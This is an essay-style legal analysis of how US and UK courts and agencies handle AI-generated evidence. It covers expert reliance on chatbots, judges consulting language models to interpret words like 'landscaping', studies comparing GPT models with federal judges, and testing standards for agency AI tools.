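Bellin's proposal does have an advantage that may matter in practice. When a judge admits hearsay, Rule 806 lets the opponent attack the absent speaker's credibility, including with the speaker's own inconsistent statements. If the rule also covered AI systems, the homeowner's lawyer could give the chatbot the same photographs again and show the jury any estimates that differed from $38,000.

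In *Machine Testimony*, Roth argues more generally that courts have tried to force machine output into categories made for other things, such as hearsay, with incoherent results even where they do some good. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 shows one way this can happen in English criminal law. If a machine's statement depends on information from a person, the party offering the statement must prove that the information was accurate. For a chatbot, that would mean checking what the user typed, but the mistake could just as easily be in the model's inference. Shilun Zhou has applied the act's hearsay rule to chatbot opinions and drawn lessons for reform in China, according to the HKU Law research blog (*Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted*, 2026).

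Bellin's change seems like a good way to stop a police officer from repeating a chatbot's accusation. It would do much less to identify which AI-generated assessments deserve belief. For that, Bellin and the Justice Department both depend on judges to apply Rule 702 well when an expert testifies. Courts have now issued enough rulings to assess how well judges have done so.

### Experts who used a chatbot as a check

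*Matter of Weber* (2024), the New York trust case in which Charles Ranson could not recall his Copilot prompt, favors existing law, even though Judge Schopf announced a new rule. Before discussing AI, Schopf had found that the trustee breached no duty, so there were no damages to calculate, and had rejected Ranson's figures on ordinary grounds. The discussion of AI therefore did not change the result. Ranson's use of Copilot also came out in his testimony, without any rule requiring him to disclose it.

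Schopf complained that nobody had testified about whether Ranson's Copilot calculations allowed for fund fees or taxes. But when he tried Copilot himself, his prompt didn't mention them either, or specify whether to reinvest the dividends.

All three answers were around $950,000 for the $250,000 investment, which implies growth of more than 8.6% a year. Compounding the Vanguard fund's annual returns, with dividends reinvested, gives roughly $830,000, so Copilot was probably wrong by more than $100,000 on every computer. Schopf worried about the spread of about $3,000 between the answers and seems to have missed this much larger error.

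A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, criticizes the ruling for treating AI as a special case. An expert who calculates investment returns in Excel probably has to hand over the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions and arithmetic, and one who asks a chatbot should have to hand over the queries for the same reason. On this view, the court needed only to remind experts that they must show their work. Schopf's definition of AI makes the criticism more persuasive, because it includes any "computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence," which a determined lawyer could try to apply to ordinary software.

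The comparison with Excel is limited because a spreadsheet contains its formulas, so an opponent can find the cell where the calculation went wrong. A prompt and an answer may not show how the model reached the answer. Ranson could have reduced this problem by having the chatbot write a short program for the calculation and giving the program to the other side, but no such program exists for an opinion about whether a trustee was prudent.

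In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York was much more lenient. The plaintiff's expert had concluded that a maul, a heavy tool for splitting logs, had a defective design. After finishing his report, he used ChatGPT to confirm his conclusion. The defense moved to exclude him, but the court refused because it saw "little risk" that the chatbot had impaired his method. In a treatise excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, former federal judge Katherine Forrest explains that the expert based his opinion on decades of experience and his own analysis.

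That seems right as a decision about the expert. Asking a chatbot about a sound conclusion after reaching it doesn't make the conclusion worse, but it may not make it better either, and Forrest mentions no evidence that ChatGPT can judge the design of a maul. Jurors who hear that ChatGPT agreed with the expert might treat it as a second opinion. A judge could admit the expert's opinion and exclude the chatbot's agreement, which would avoid any argument about ChatGPT's reliability.

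### False citations and unexplained scores

Courts have been much stricter when an expert's report contains an obvious AI error. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) was a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, filed a declaration defending the law. He had drafted parts of it with an AI tool and had not noticed that the declaration cited nonexistent academic articles. The judge excluded it without having to decide whether he was right about deepfakes, because his failure to check the citations had destroyed its reliability.

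Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* reports that courts have paid less attention to AI use that has no apparent defect. Judges readily punish invented sources but have seldom examined whether a model's judgment was sound. Much of this difference is probably due to how easily each kind of error can be checked. The other side can catch a false citation just by looking for the article, but a bad valuation may contain nothing that anyone can look up.

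*Jackson v. Nuvasive* (2025), a patent case in Delaware, came closer to such an examination. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, use it to warn lawyers about experts who rely on software they don't understand. The defendant's damages expert had used two commercial tools to estimate how important eight patents were. The expert could not explain how one of them, Derwent, calculates the impact score it gives each patent.

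He did understand the second tool, IPlytics, which its maker markets as AI-powered. But he had weighted all of its input factors equally without connecting them to a patent's value. One factor was the number of inventors listed, which the judge considered a dubious sign of value. The judge excluded his testimony.

Defenders of existing law have this kind of scrutiny in mind, and it worked here partly because IPlytics uses factors that a judge can read and question. A language model's stated reasons for valuing a patent might not be what produced the figure, so a judge would need to see how accurately the model has valued patents with known sale prices or royalties. Neither *Jackson* nor *Weber* involved a test like that.

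Capra was encouraged by these two cases, writing in his memo that courts seem to be using *Daubert* "quite well" when an expert relies on AI, and that nobody had shown that Rule 702 was hard to adapt. He meant this as an argument for building Rule 707 on Rule 702, but opponents of Rule 707 could also quote it. The cases suggest only that judges will exclude an expert who can't explain his tool or can't justify how he used it. They don't show what a judge would do with an expert who had saved every prompt and could describe in general terms how language models work, but had never checked whether the model he used was good at the task.

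Legal scholars disagree about how the existing rules apply to a system whose reasoning cannot be explained. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue in *Machines Like Me* (2024) that *Daubert* requires an expert to trace how a system reached its conclusion in the case at hand. No one can do this for a neural network, the kind of system behind a language model, so they would exclude its output however accurate it was. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, in *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), would accept good independent tests in place of an explanation, although they doubted anyone had yet run tests that would satisfy *Daubert*. Xavier Rodriguez and Richard Lapp suggest that engineers and data scientists could address the lack of explanation by testifying about how the system works and how its developers trained it.

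Feigenson and Carney have the better argument. They borrow a comparison from a standard AI textbook between an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe and one that has made 100 safe flights but has no guaranteed explanation. Most people would board the second. A judge who agreed with Jurs and DeVito would still exclude a well-tested model, and under *Joiner* an appeals court could uphold either that ruling or the opposite one. Whether existing law is enough, as the Justice Department's side says, therefore depends a good deal on which reading of it the judge adopts.

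### Making experts disclose their prompts

All of these readings require the other side to find out what the expert did. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that a court has treated an expert's AI prompts as part of his methodology, which the other side may demand to see. Prompts would then be like the settings of a statistical model or the criteria for choosing a dataset, which experts have long had to disclose. The firm thinks the ruling has little precedent. It warns that the ruling could expose prompts even when the expert used AI only to sort documents, and that parties may start demanding entire prompt histories.

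Handing over prompts is a burden, since an expert might type hundreds while working on a report. But the ruling addresses the main problem in *Weber* without a new evidence rule, and an expert who expects to hand over his prompts will save them. A sensible limit would be to require the prompts behind anything that supports or tests the expert's opinion, but not those used only to correct grammar.

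The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil courts in England and Wales, has proposed something similar. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), considered whether lawyers and experts need rules for AI. The final report followed in October with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Experts would have to declare when AI has generated or influenced the substantive content of their reports.

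The declaration would need enough detail "to enable the expert's evidence to be scrutinised and tested effectively" (quoted in Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). Under a stricter rule, ordinary witnesses would have to declare that AI had *not* generated or influenced the substance of their statements. The aim is to make sure the evidence is in their own words.

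The council rejected a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in their written arguments, because lawyers already answer for what they sign. The recommendation on experts would require a change to the Civil Procedure Rules, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026). *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had already told experts to be open about AI.

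The council's approach is close to the existing-law position, but adds a duty to give opponents the information they need to argue that a model is unreliable. It would rely on opponents to use that information, and would not require anyone to prove that the model is reliable.

Experts could read "influenced" too narrowly. The expert in *Ferlito* could say that ChatGPT only confirmed what he had already written, and declare nothing. But he would presumably have gone back to his analysis if ChatGPT's output had contradicted it, so the confirmation did affect his decision to leave the report as it was. It would be safer to require experts to declare these checks too, which would take one sentence.

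### When the model is the measuring instrument

In *Weber* and *Ferlito*, the experts could defend their use of a chatbot by saying that it had only checked their own work. An expert in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a copyright case in federal court in California, cannot say this because he used a language model to do the measuring. In that case, a group of authors alleges that the software company Databricks and its subsidiary Mosaic ML trained language models on their works. *Judge Lets AI Copyright Claims Against Databricks Proceed* (Weld, 2026) reports that the judge let the claims proceed in April 2026.

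Part of the dispute is whether the defendants' AI model memorized the authors' writing. The defendants asked the judge to exclude the authors' expert on this question. According to Mealey's *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026), they argued that the witness prompted ChatGPT and parroted its outputs, which doesn't make him an expert given the limitations of language models. According to Mealey's *Authors* (2026), the authors replied in August that he is an expert in training and using such models, and that using one for testing is no reason to exclude him.

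AI researchers often use a technique called "LLM-as-judge" because they have far more text to grade than people have time to read. In a typical version, the researcher prompts the model under investigation and collects its output. The researcher then gives a second model this output, the original, and instructions for scoring how similar the two are. The scores from many such comparisons become the data.

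How much this matters depends on what the expert was trying to measure. He wouldn't need ChatGPT to find out whether a model reproduces passages word for word, because ordinary software can count matching words and anyone can check the count. But the authors also say that the model memorized their styles. A simple count can't establish that, so ChatGPT's score for style is an opinion about a literary question.

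The defendants have a point about parroting, but the method may still be sound. A language model might judge resemblance as well as a literature professor does, and more consistently. The expert could support the method by having human readers grade a sample of the same pairs without seeing ChatGPT's scores, then reporting how often their grades matched ChatGPT's. He could also include books published after the defendants' model finished training. If ChatGPT also scored those books as memorized, its scores for the authors' books would be very weak evidence.

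A judge can ask for all of this under the existing Rule 702, or decide that the expert's qualifications are enough and leave the rest to cross-examination. There does not appear to be a ruling yet.

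## The case for letting judges consult models as an aid

Rule 702 covers evidence that parties offer. Some judges and scholars think that a judge who asks a chatbot about a puzzling word is using it to aid their own thinking, as they would a dictionary, and that no admissibility test applies because nobody has offered anything in evidence. They also think the model should be compared with human judges, who misread texts and disagree with one another, rather than with a perfect reader.

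The comparison with a dictionary works better for questions of law than for questions of fact. Judges may research the law however they like, and nobody asks for a dictionary's error rate. The meaning of a statute is a question of law, and the meaning of a contract usually is too if its wording is clear. But the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. Judges have asked chatbots both what "landscaping" means and how hot a parked car gets, and the second question is harder to justify.

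### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline for a client in Alabama, with a retaining wall around the pit and a decorative wooden cap on top. After a child got hurt, Snell's insurer refused to cover the claim. His policy covered landscaping but did not define the term. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the insurer because Snell had stated in his application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Judge Kevin Newsom joined the ruling but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping" before the court decided the case on other grounds.

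Newsom had started with dictionaries. Some definitions stressed plants, which would leave out walkways and accent lights. Others stressed appearance, which would leave out regrading a yard to keep the basement dry, a job he had once done himself and considered landscaping. The trampoline in the photographs didn't look like landscaping to him, but he couldn't explain why.

So he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." ChatGPT defined it as altering an area's visible features for aesthetic or practical purposes, with paths, fences and water features among the examples. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard answered the same question more equivocally. It gave a broad definition that includes the trampoline and a narrow one that doesn't, and ended, "There is no right or wrong answer."

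Newsom argues for taking such answers seriously mainly because ordinary meaning depends on how people talk, and language models learn from an enormous amount of what people have written. A survey of the public would measure usage more directly, but no court has time to run one for every disputed word. He considers models' invented facts one of the most serious objections, though he thinks they matter less when a judge wants a general definition than when the question has one specific answer. He also points out that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary over another, whereas he printed every question and answer in an appendix.

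The argument about training data is weaker than it looks, because developers train a chatbot further after it has learned from internet text, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Its definition of "landscaping" therefore reflects that later training as well as common usage, and is not a count of how people use the word. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues warn lawyers not to accept chatbots' interpretations of legal texts without checking them.

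Disclosure is the better argument, since any reader can see what Newsom asked and criticize it. But readers couldn't repeat all of his queries, because Google had already replaced Bard by the time the opinion came out. A dictionary definition can still be checked in the same edition decades later.

In hindsight, Newsom thought he should have asked only the general question, because applying a definition to the facts is the judge's job. Using the model only as a dictionary, however, gives up most of the help he wanted. He already had several broad definitions but had difficulty deciding whether a trampoline fit them, because a definition that covers any visible change to land for practical purposes would probably also cover a parking lot.

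### When one answer hides another

A single definition can also hide a word's other meanings. Newsom himself found that ChatGPT's answer about "toboggan" mentioned only the sled, although in parts of the American South and Midland the word means a knitted cap. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones.

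Courts generally read an ambiguous insurance policy in the policyholder's favor, so a second reasonable reading can decide the case. If a chatbot had answered only that a trampoline is not landscaping, a judge who stopped there might have ruled against Snell without noticing a reading that would have helped him.

Bard's reply shows that this isn't inevitable, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues agree. A judge can ask a model for the best case for each reading. They also worry that a chatbot's interpretation, unlike an institution's, has no identifiable author and no procedure for contesting it. That worry applies better to one of their examples, an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts." It applies less well to a judge who signs a published opinion, because the litigant, like Snell, knows who decided the case.

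### Asking the same question thirty times

A few months later Newsom tried again. Joseph Deleon had robbed a convenience store cashier at gunpoint in about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for robbery if anyone was "physically restrained." In *United States v. Deleon*, Rosenbaum (2024) wrote for the court that its precedents required the increase, then argued in a separate opinion that those precedents had misread the phrase. Newsom agreed with her on both points.

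He knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT and Claude what it ordinarily means. When he asked Claude again, the wording of the answer changed. This unnerved him, because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time. He then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, using a new chat every time.

The 30 answers varied in length and in their examples, but Newsom found that they shared a common core, in which someone uses bodily force or a tangible object, such as handcuffs, to stop a person from moving. He concluded that the small variations were harmless and even encouraging, reasoning that if he could ask every speaker of American English what the phrase means, their wording would vary too.

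This is a more sensible reaction than Judge Schopf's to Copilot's slightly different answers in *Weber*. But it differs from a survey because ten answers from Claude come from one model rather than ten people. They indicate how settled that model's answer is, but a model that had learned a wrong definition could repeat it ten times. Agreement among three models is somewhat better evidence, though they learned from much of the same text. Asking 30 times in one day also can't reveal changes over months. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports that the researcher Carissa Chen found such changes in an experiment with more than 800,000 queries.

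The common core of the answers also doesn't settle the disputed point. At least three of Claude's ten answers in *Deleon* list blocking someone's path, which doesn't require touching them, as a form of physical restraint. The answers therefore fit Newsom's reading of the guideline. But he still preferred the general question, so he didn't ask whether pointing a gun at a cashier counts, which was the hard question in the case.

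### Reading contracts with a model

Newsom took several of his precautions from Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors who coined the term "generative interpretation" for using language models to estimate what a contract means. Their article *Generative Interpretation* (2024) starts from an old dispute over how judges should read contracts. Some judges keep to the written words, which is cheap and predictable but can miss what the parties meant. Others also look at emails, negotiations and trade customs, which may bring them closer to that meaning but costs more and lets each side offer self-serving evidence.

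Arbel and Hoffman think a model offers a middle course. The judge gives it the contract and limited context, and asks what the parties most likely meant. Suppose a bakery promised to deliver a wedding cake "by the weekend," and the model puts a 60% probability on Friday evening as the deadline. The judge then adds an email in which the bakery acknowledged that the couple would set up on Friday night, and the figure rises to 85%. The change roughly measures how much the email matters. Arbel and Hoffman tried similar methods on contracts from well-known cases, and they advise users to vary the prompt and report the range of answers.

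Consulting models would be most valuable in small disputes. A couple can't spend $20,000 on lawyers to argue about an $800 cake, so the alternative to a cheap estimate may be no decision. A model's estimate is easy to overrate because its percentages look like measurements, but their value depends on the model's calibration. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of this whole approach, describes the approach's supporters as cautious optimists who consider models already "good enough." Whether models are good enough surely depends on how much money is at stake and what the court would do otherwise.

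Supporters can cite *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which reports that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the researchers varied the model family, settings and prompt. The paper also argues that courts can measure a model's uncertainty and so decide when to be skeptical. This would make models more predictable for people drafting contracts, who want to know in advance how a court will read what they write.

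But whether models agree may depend on the subject. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, connects the choice of model to an old argument about whether a contract is a promise that a party ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner considers choosing a model itself an exercise of legal judgment. Models could easily agree on what "weekend" means but disagree on whether the bakery did wrong by selling the cake to a higher bidder, and a judge who consulted only one model wouldn't discover the disagreement.

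Courts have not settled whether it is proper for judges to consult models as an aid. In August 2026, more than two years after *Snell*, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* was still examining whether courts can use models to interpret insurance policies.

### A dog in a hot car

The analogy with a dictionary is weaker when a judge asks about facts. Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car in Washington, D.C., for about an hour and 20 minutes on a 98-degree day, with the windows open a few inches. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, although nobody had measured the temperature in the car and an animal control officer testified that Cinnamon looked fine. *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025) reversed the conviction by two votes to one and included the appeals court's first published discussion of judges using AI.

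Joshua Deahl, who dissented, thought it was common knowledge that a dog would suffer in those conditions. To check, he asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car like this is harmful. The reply began with an unqualified yes, and his three law clerks got the same result. He then asked about an older case, in which the court had reversed the conviction of an owner who left a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25 degrees. ChatGPT answered that the harm depended on the dog's health, coat and shelter. Deahl thought the contrast supported his view that the older conviction deserved reversal and Ross's did not. He conceded that ChatGPT is a poor proxy for common knowledge, since it can also answer questions most people can't, such as what the 41st element in the periodic table is.

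Judge Shanker, writing for the majority, responded by asking ChatGPT to value a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid. In an earlier theft case, the court had held that the evidence didn't prove such a car was worth at least $1,000. ChatGPT's estimate was $3,000 to $5,000, so its confidence was a bad guide to what prosecutors had proved. Deahl then asked ChatGPT whether the car was worth more than $1,000 *beyond a reasonable doubt*, and this time its answer was that it depended on mileage, condition and other factors.

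Each judge had found a question whose answer supported him. Deahl's version is closer to what a criminal court has to decide, but he wrote it after seeing the result he wanted to rebut. More seriously, his first prompt mentioned the open windows but not the shade, which the majority considered important and Deahl thought minimal. His view of a disputed fact was therefore already in the question, so the answer could hardly count as an independent check on it. Ross's lawyer would presumably have pointed this out if anyone had shown her the prompt before the ruling.

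The parties can't contest what a judge looks up alone, and this is the strongest reason for treating a judge's query to a model differently from a glance at a dictionary. Judges were looking things up alone long before chatbots. The majority in *Ross* quoted a government website stating that air under trees can be as much as 25 degrees cooler than air above nearby blacktop, but it expressly declined to rely on the figure, noting that adversarial testing at trial might have debunked it.

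Judge John Howard, who joined the majority, approved of both colleagues' queries. He saw them as a way to help a judge think without delegating the decision. He worried about confidentiality, because a judge who uploads briefs to a chatbot before the court announces who will hear the case could reveal the assigned judges or expose private details in the records.

Howard's distinction between helping and deciding is reasonable, but outsiders will struggle to apply it. The answers Deahl received, like those Newsom received in *Deleon*, matched what the judge already believed, so readers can't tell from the opinions what either would have done with an unwelcome answer. A judge could remove much of the doubt by sending the parties the prompts and answers before ruling and inviting them to respond, which would take a few days. Newsom disclosed his in full only with the decision, when Snell's lawyers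 could do little except ask for a rehearing.

### Giving models and judges the same case

Researchers can test the claim that models compare well with human judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges. The materials came from a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant came across as more or less sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it.

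GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. Law students in the earlier experiment had behaved in much the same way. The federal judges did the opposite, and the defendant's portrayal influenced them. Posner and Saran called GPT-4o "a formalist judge, not a human judge." They tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used GPT-5 and a more ordinary dispute. In Lawtee's description in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a ride and causes an accident that injures the friend. The researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were and where the accident happened, which can affect whose law applies. They also varied whether the law was a precise rule, like a 55-mph speed limit, or a looser standard, like a duty to drive reasonably.

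GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time. The 61 federal judges who decided the same case did worse, and some made mistakes even when a precise rule applied. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, and an unlikable defendant with precedent on his side has good reason to prefer the model to a judge. But researchers can score a decision only if the case has a correct answer, and many appeals reach court because the law is arguable. The scoring also counts any departure from the law as an error. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner, describes an alternative "realist" approach in which fairness and sympathy also affect decisions. Letting them affect the decision would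 be improper in a dispute over whose law governs a car accident, but a judge choosing a sentence within a wide range is supposed to consider the individual defendant.

In *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, Zhang and Xu (2025) similarly object that the consistency that helps a model with tasks like contract review can count against it when a case depends on values. They also observe that people may have to know the right answer already to spot a model's mistake, which is a problem for a judge who consults a model because she doesn't know the answer.

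Both experiments also had the model decide cases, while Newsom and Howard want it only to advise judges. A test of their proposal would compare judges who have a model's help with judges who don't. A reminder of the precedent might correct a judge who had been misled by sympathy, or she might ignore it, or keep asking until she got an answer she liked.

### How much judges disagree

The phrase from *Deleon* illustrates how far human judges diverge when they read the same words. By Rosenbaum's count, five federal appeals courts, including her own, apply the increase when a robber uses a gun to restrict a victim's movement, even without physical contact or confinement. The Fifth, Seventh, Ninth and D.C. Circuits, among others, require more than pointing a gun and giving an order. The Third Circuit weighs five factors. A robber who did what Deleon did would therefore probably face a higher recommended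 sentence in Florida than in Illinois under the same guideline.

Human decisions may also vary for worse reasons. *Generative Gap Filling* cites a 2011 study of parole rulings in which the share of favorable decisions fell during each session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that the cases were not heard in random order, so hunger may not explain the pattern. The split over "physically restrained" is more reliable evidence of variation because the courts published their reasons.

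It would be unfair to demand that a model give the one right answer to a question that divides appeals courts this evenly. The courts' disagreement is also useful, because Rosenbaum could point to the other courts as a reason for hers to reconsider. If every court had relied on the same few models, robbers in Florida and Illinois might have been treated the same, but a mistake in the shared definition would have been harder to notice. The disagreement doesn't excuse a wrong answer about how hot Ross's car was, because someone could have measured that with a thermometer.

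## The case for a separate standard in government agencies

The arguments over Rule 707, hearsay and judges' own queries all concern courts. Government agencies decide far more cases than courts do. They determine who gets disability benefits, who may stay in a country and who keeps a research grant, and most of these decisions never reach a judge. Supporters of a separate standard think the expert-witness test is the wrong one for this work. They want agencies to show that a tool works before using it and to keep checking it afterwards, instead of arguing about its reliability in every case.

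### Why the courtroom test does not carry over

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the basic rules for how US federal agencies make decisions. At a formal hearing, an agency may receive any oral or documentary evidence, and needs only a policy of excluding what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. It may admit hearsay, and it may hear an expert without first requiring proof that the expert's method is reliable. The final order must still rest on "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence," so reliability mostly affects how much weight the agency gives evidence rather than whether it admits it. Many decisions, including most about grants, involve no formal hearing and follow even looser procedures.

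One reason for the difference is that agencies have no juries. Judges screen expert testimony partly because they worry that jurors unfamiliar with it will trust it too readily. A disability examiner reads medical opinions every day and should be harder to impress. This is a reasonable argument for letting examiners read doctors' letters without that screening, but it is weaker for language models, because an examiner who has read doctors' opinions for 20 years may have no experience judging a language model's output.

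Rule 702 also works best when someone objects. At a Social Security disability hearing, the government usually sends no lawyer, and many claimants don't have one either. The official in charge is supposed to develop the case both for and against the claimant. If an AI-generated assessment counted against a claimant without a lawyer, probably nobody at the hearing would know how to challenge it.

The number of cases is another reason for a separate standard. The Social Security Administration decides roughly two million initial disability claims a year, mostly on paper. Arguing about reliability for an hour in each case would occupy more than a thousand people full time. Claimants already wait months for an answer, and a more careful procedure that added another year would harm some of them more than an occasional error would.

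### The expert who kept her data

American courts review an agency's findings of fact under the substantial evidence standard, which is much easier to meet than Rule 702, as the Supreme Court's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) shows.

Michael Biestek worked in construction until he developed a degenerative spine condition, hepatitis C and depression. He couldn't return to that work, so his claim for disability benefits depended on whether there were enough other jobs he could do. The agency relied on a vocational expert, Erin O'Callaghan, who testified that the country had 240,000 jobs for bench assemblers and 120,000 for sorters. When Biestek's lawyer asked where she got these numbers, she said they came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and her own labor market surveys.

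Biestek's lawyer asked to see the surveys. O'Callaghan refused because they were in confidential client files. The lawyer suggested removing the clients' names, but the administrative law judge (the agency official running the hearing) declined to require O'Callaghan to produce the surveys. Biestek lost his claim to benefits for October 2009 to May 2013. In a federal trial, the rules of procedure would have required O'Callaghan to hand over the data.

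Six justices rejected Biestek's argument that an expert who withholds her data on request can never supply substantial evidence. Justice Elena Kagan explained that the standard requires only "more than a mere scintilla," meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. She imagined an expert with excellent credentials and a history of sound testimony, who describes her surveys, uses a well-accepted method to extrapolate from them and answers every question well. Kagan reasoned that a reasonable person could believe this expert without seeing the data, and that refusing to hand it over would not change anything the expert had said. She accepted that a refusal could make a less convincing expert's testimony fail the standard, but thought courts should decide this case by case. Because Biestek had asked only for a general rule, the majority did not decide whether O'Callaghan's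 testimony met the standard.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought O'Callaghan's testimony plainly wasn't substantial evidence. The bureau's figures are not detailed enough to have produced her numbers, so they could only have come from the private surveys. For all anyone could tell, he wrote, the evidence "may have come out of a hat." He relied on the old idea that people who refuse to show readily available support for a claim probably don't have much. He also recalled that the agency began hiring vocational experts after an appeals court in 1960 faulted a hearing examiner for speculating about what work a claimant could get. He worried that the agency could now base a decision on a contractor's guess instead.

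Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting separately, pointed out that O'Callaghan never said whom she had surveyed or how many surveys she had done. The dissenters seem right on the facts of Biestek's case. The majority is right that a flat rule would sometimes exclude a trustworthy expert, but the hypothetical expert Kagan described had almost nothing in common with O'Callaghan.

Suppose a language model had produced the figure of 240,000. Kagan's ideal expert earns trust through her record, her method and her answers to questions. A model could have a record if the agency had compared its estimates with good employment data. Without that comparison, a court would have only the number and an explanation that may not describe how the model reached it. This should be poor evidence even under the majority's approach. But because that approach is case by case, a court could still accept it, and *Biestek*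 does not require an agency to test a model before relying on it.

### Testing the tool instead of each answer

Agencies already use regulations to avoid repeating the same argument in every hearing. In 1978 the Social Security Administration adopted tables showing whether jobs exist for people with a given age, education, work history and physical capacity. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a back condition, objected that the agency had used the tables to refuse her benefits instead of naming jobs she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) the Supreme Court upheld the tables. The number of jobs in the economy doesn't change from one claimant to the next, so the agency could settle it once by regulation, after giving the public a chance to comment.

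How well a language model reads medical records is a similar question. Suppose the agency wants a model to assess from claimants' files whether each claimant can stand for six hours a day. Under the alternative standard, staff would first run the model on a few thousand closed files of claimants whom independent doctors had examined, and count how often it disagreed with the doctors. They would count separately for back injuries, heart disease and other conditions, because a good average can hide poor results on one condition. They would repeat the test whenever the model's configuration changed.

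Once the tool was in use, a letter refusing benefits would have to give reasons the claimant could answer, for example by citing the two clinic notes the decision relied on. The agency would save the prompt, the model version and the output. Every month, doctors who had not seen the model's answers would assess a random sample of new files. A claimant who appealed could see what the model wrote, and a person with authority to reverse the decision would review the file afresh.

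Appeals can't replace the random samples, because many people who are wrongly refused don't appeal, and those who are wrongly approved have no reason to. Appeals are still necessary when a model tests well, because a model that is right 98% of the time would be wrong about 40,000 people in two million, and the tests wouldn't identify which ones.

This standard is more demanding than Rule 702 because an agency would have to test a tool even if nobody has complained about it, while a court looks at a model only if a party offers its output and the other side objects. It is less demanding in that an individual claimant could not insist on a new demonstration that the tool is reliable in her case.

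### American law that already requires parts of this

No single US statute imposes this standard, but several parts of it already exist in law. The duty to give reasons comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, reasoning that drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under the ruling, an agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem, and explain how the facts it found led to its choice.

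Under *State Farm*, an agency that relied on a model without asking how often it was wrong would arguably have ignored an important aspect of the problem. Courts also judge an agency on the reasons it gave at the time, so it could not defend the decision with tests it ran after someone sued. But *State Farm* does not specify how much testing is enough, and judges tend to defer to agencies on technical matters, so an agency with a small and mediocre study might well win.

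The right to challenge an assessment comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which applies when government takes away something to which a person has a legal claim, such as a benefit or a secure job. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), another disability case, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error along with the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. An error rate is useful here because a judge can't sensibly estimate the risk of error without some idea of how often errors happen.

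In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a court applied due process to an algorithm. The district rated teachers partly with software from SAS, a private company, that compared their students' test results with predicted results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score, and the district didn't check the scores for errors. Judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether a data-entry mistake, a bug in the code or something else had made their scores wrong. The two sides settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

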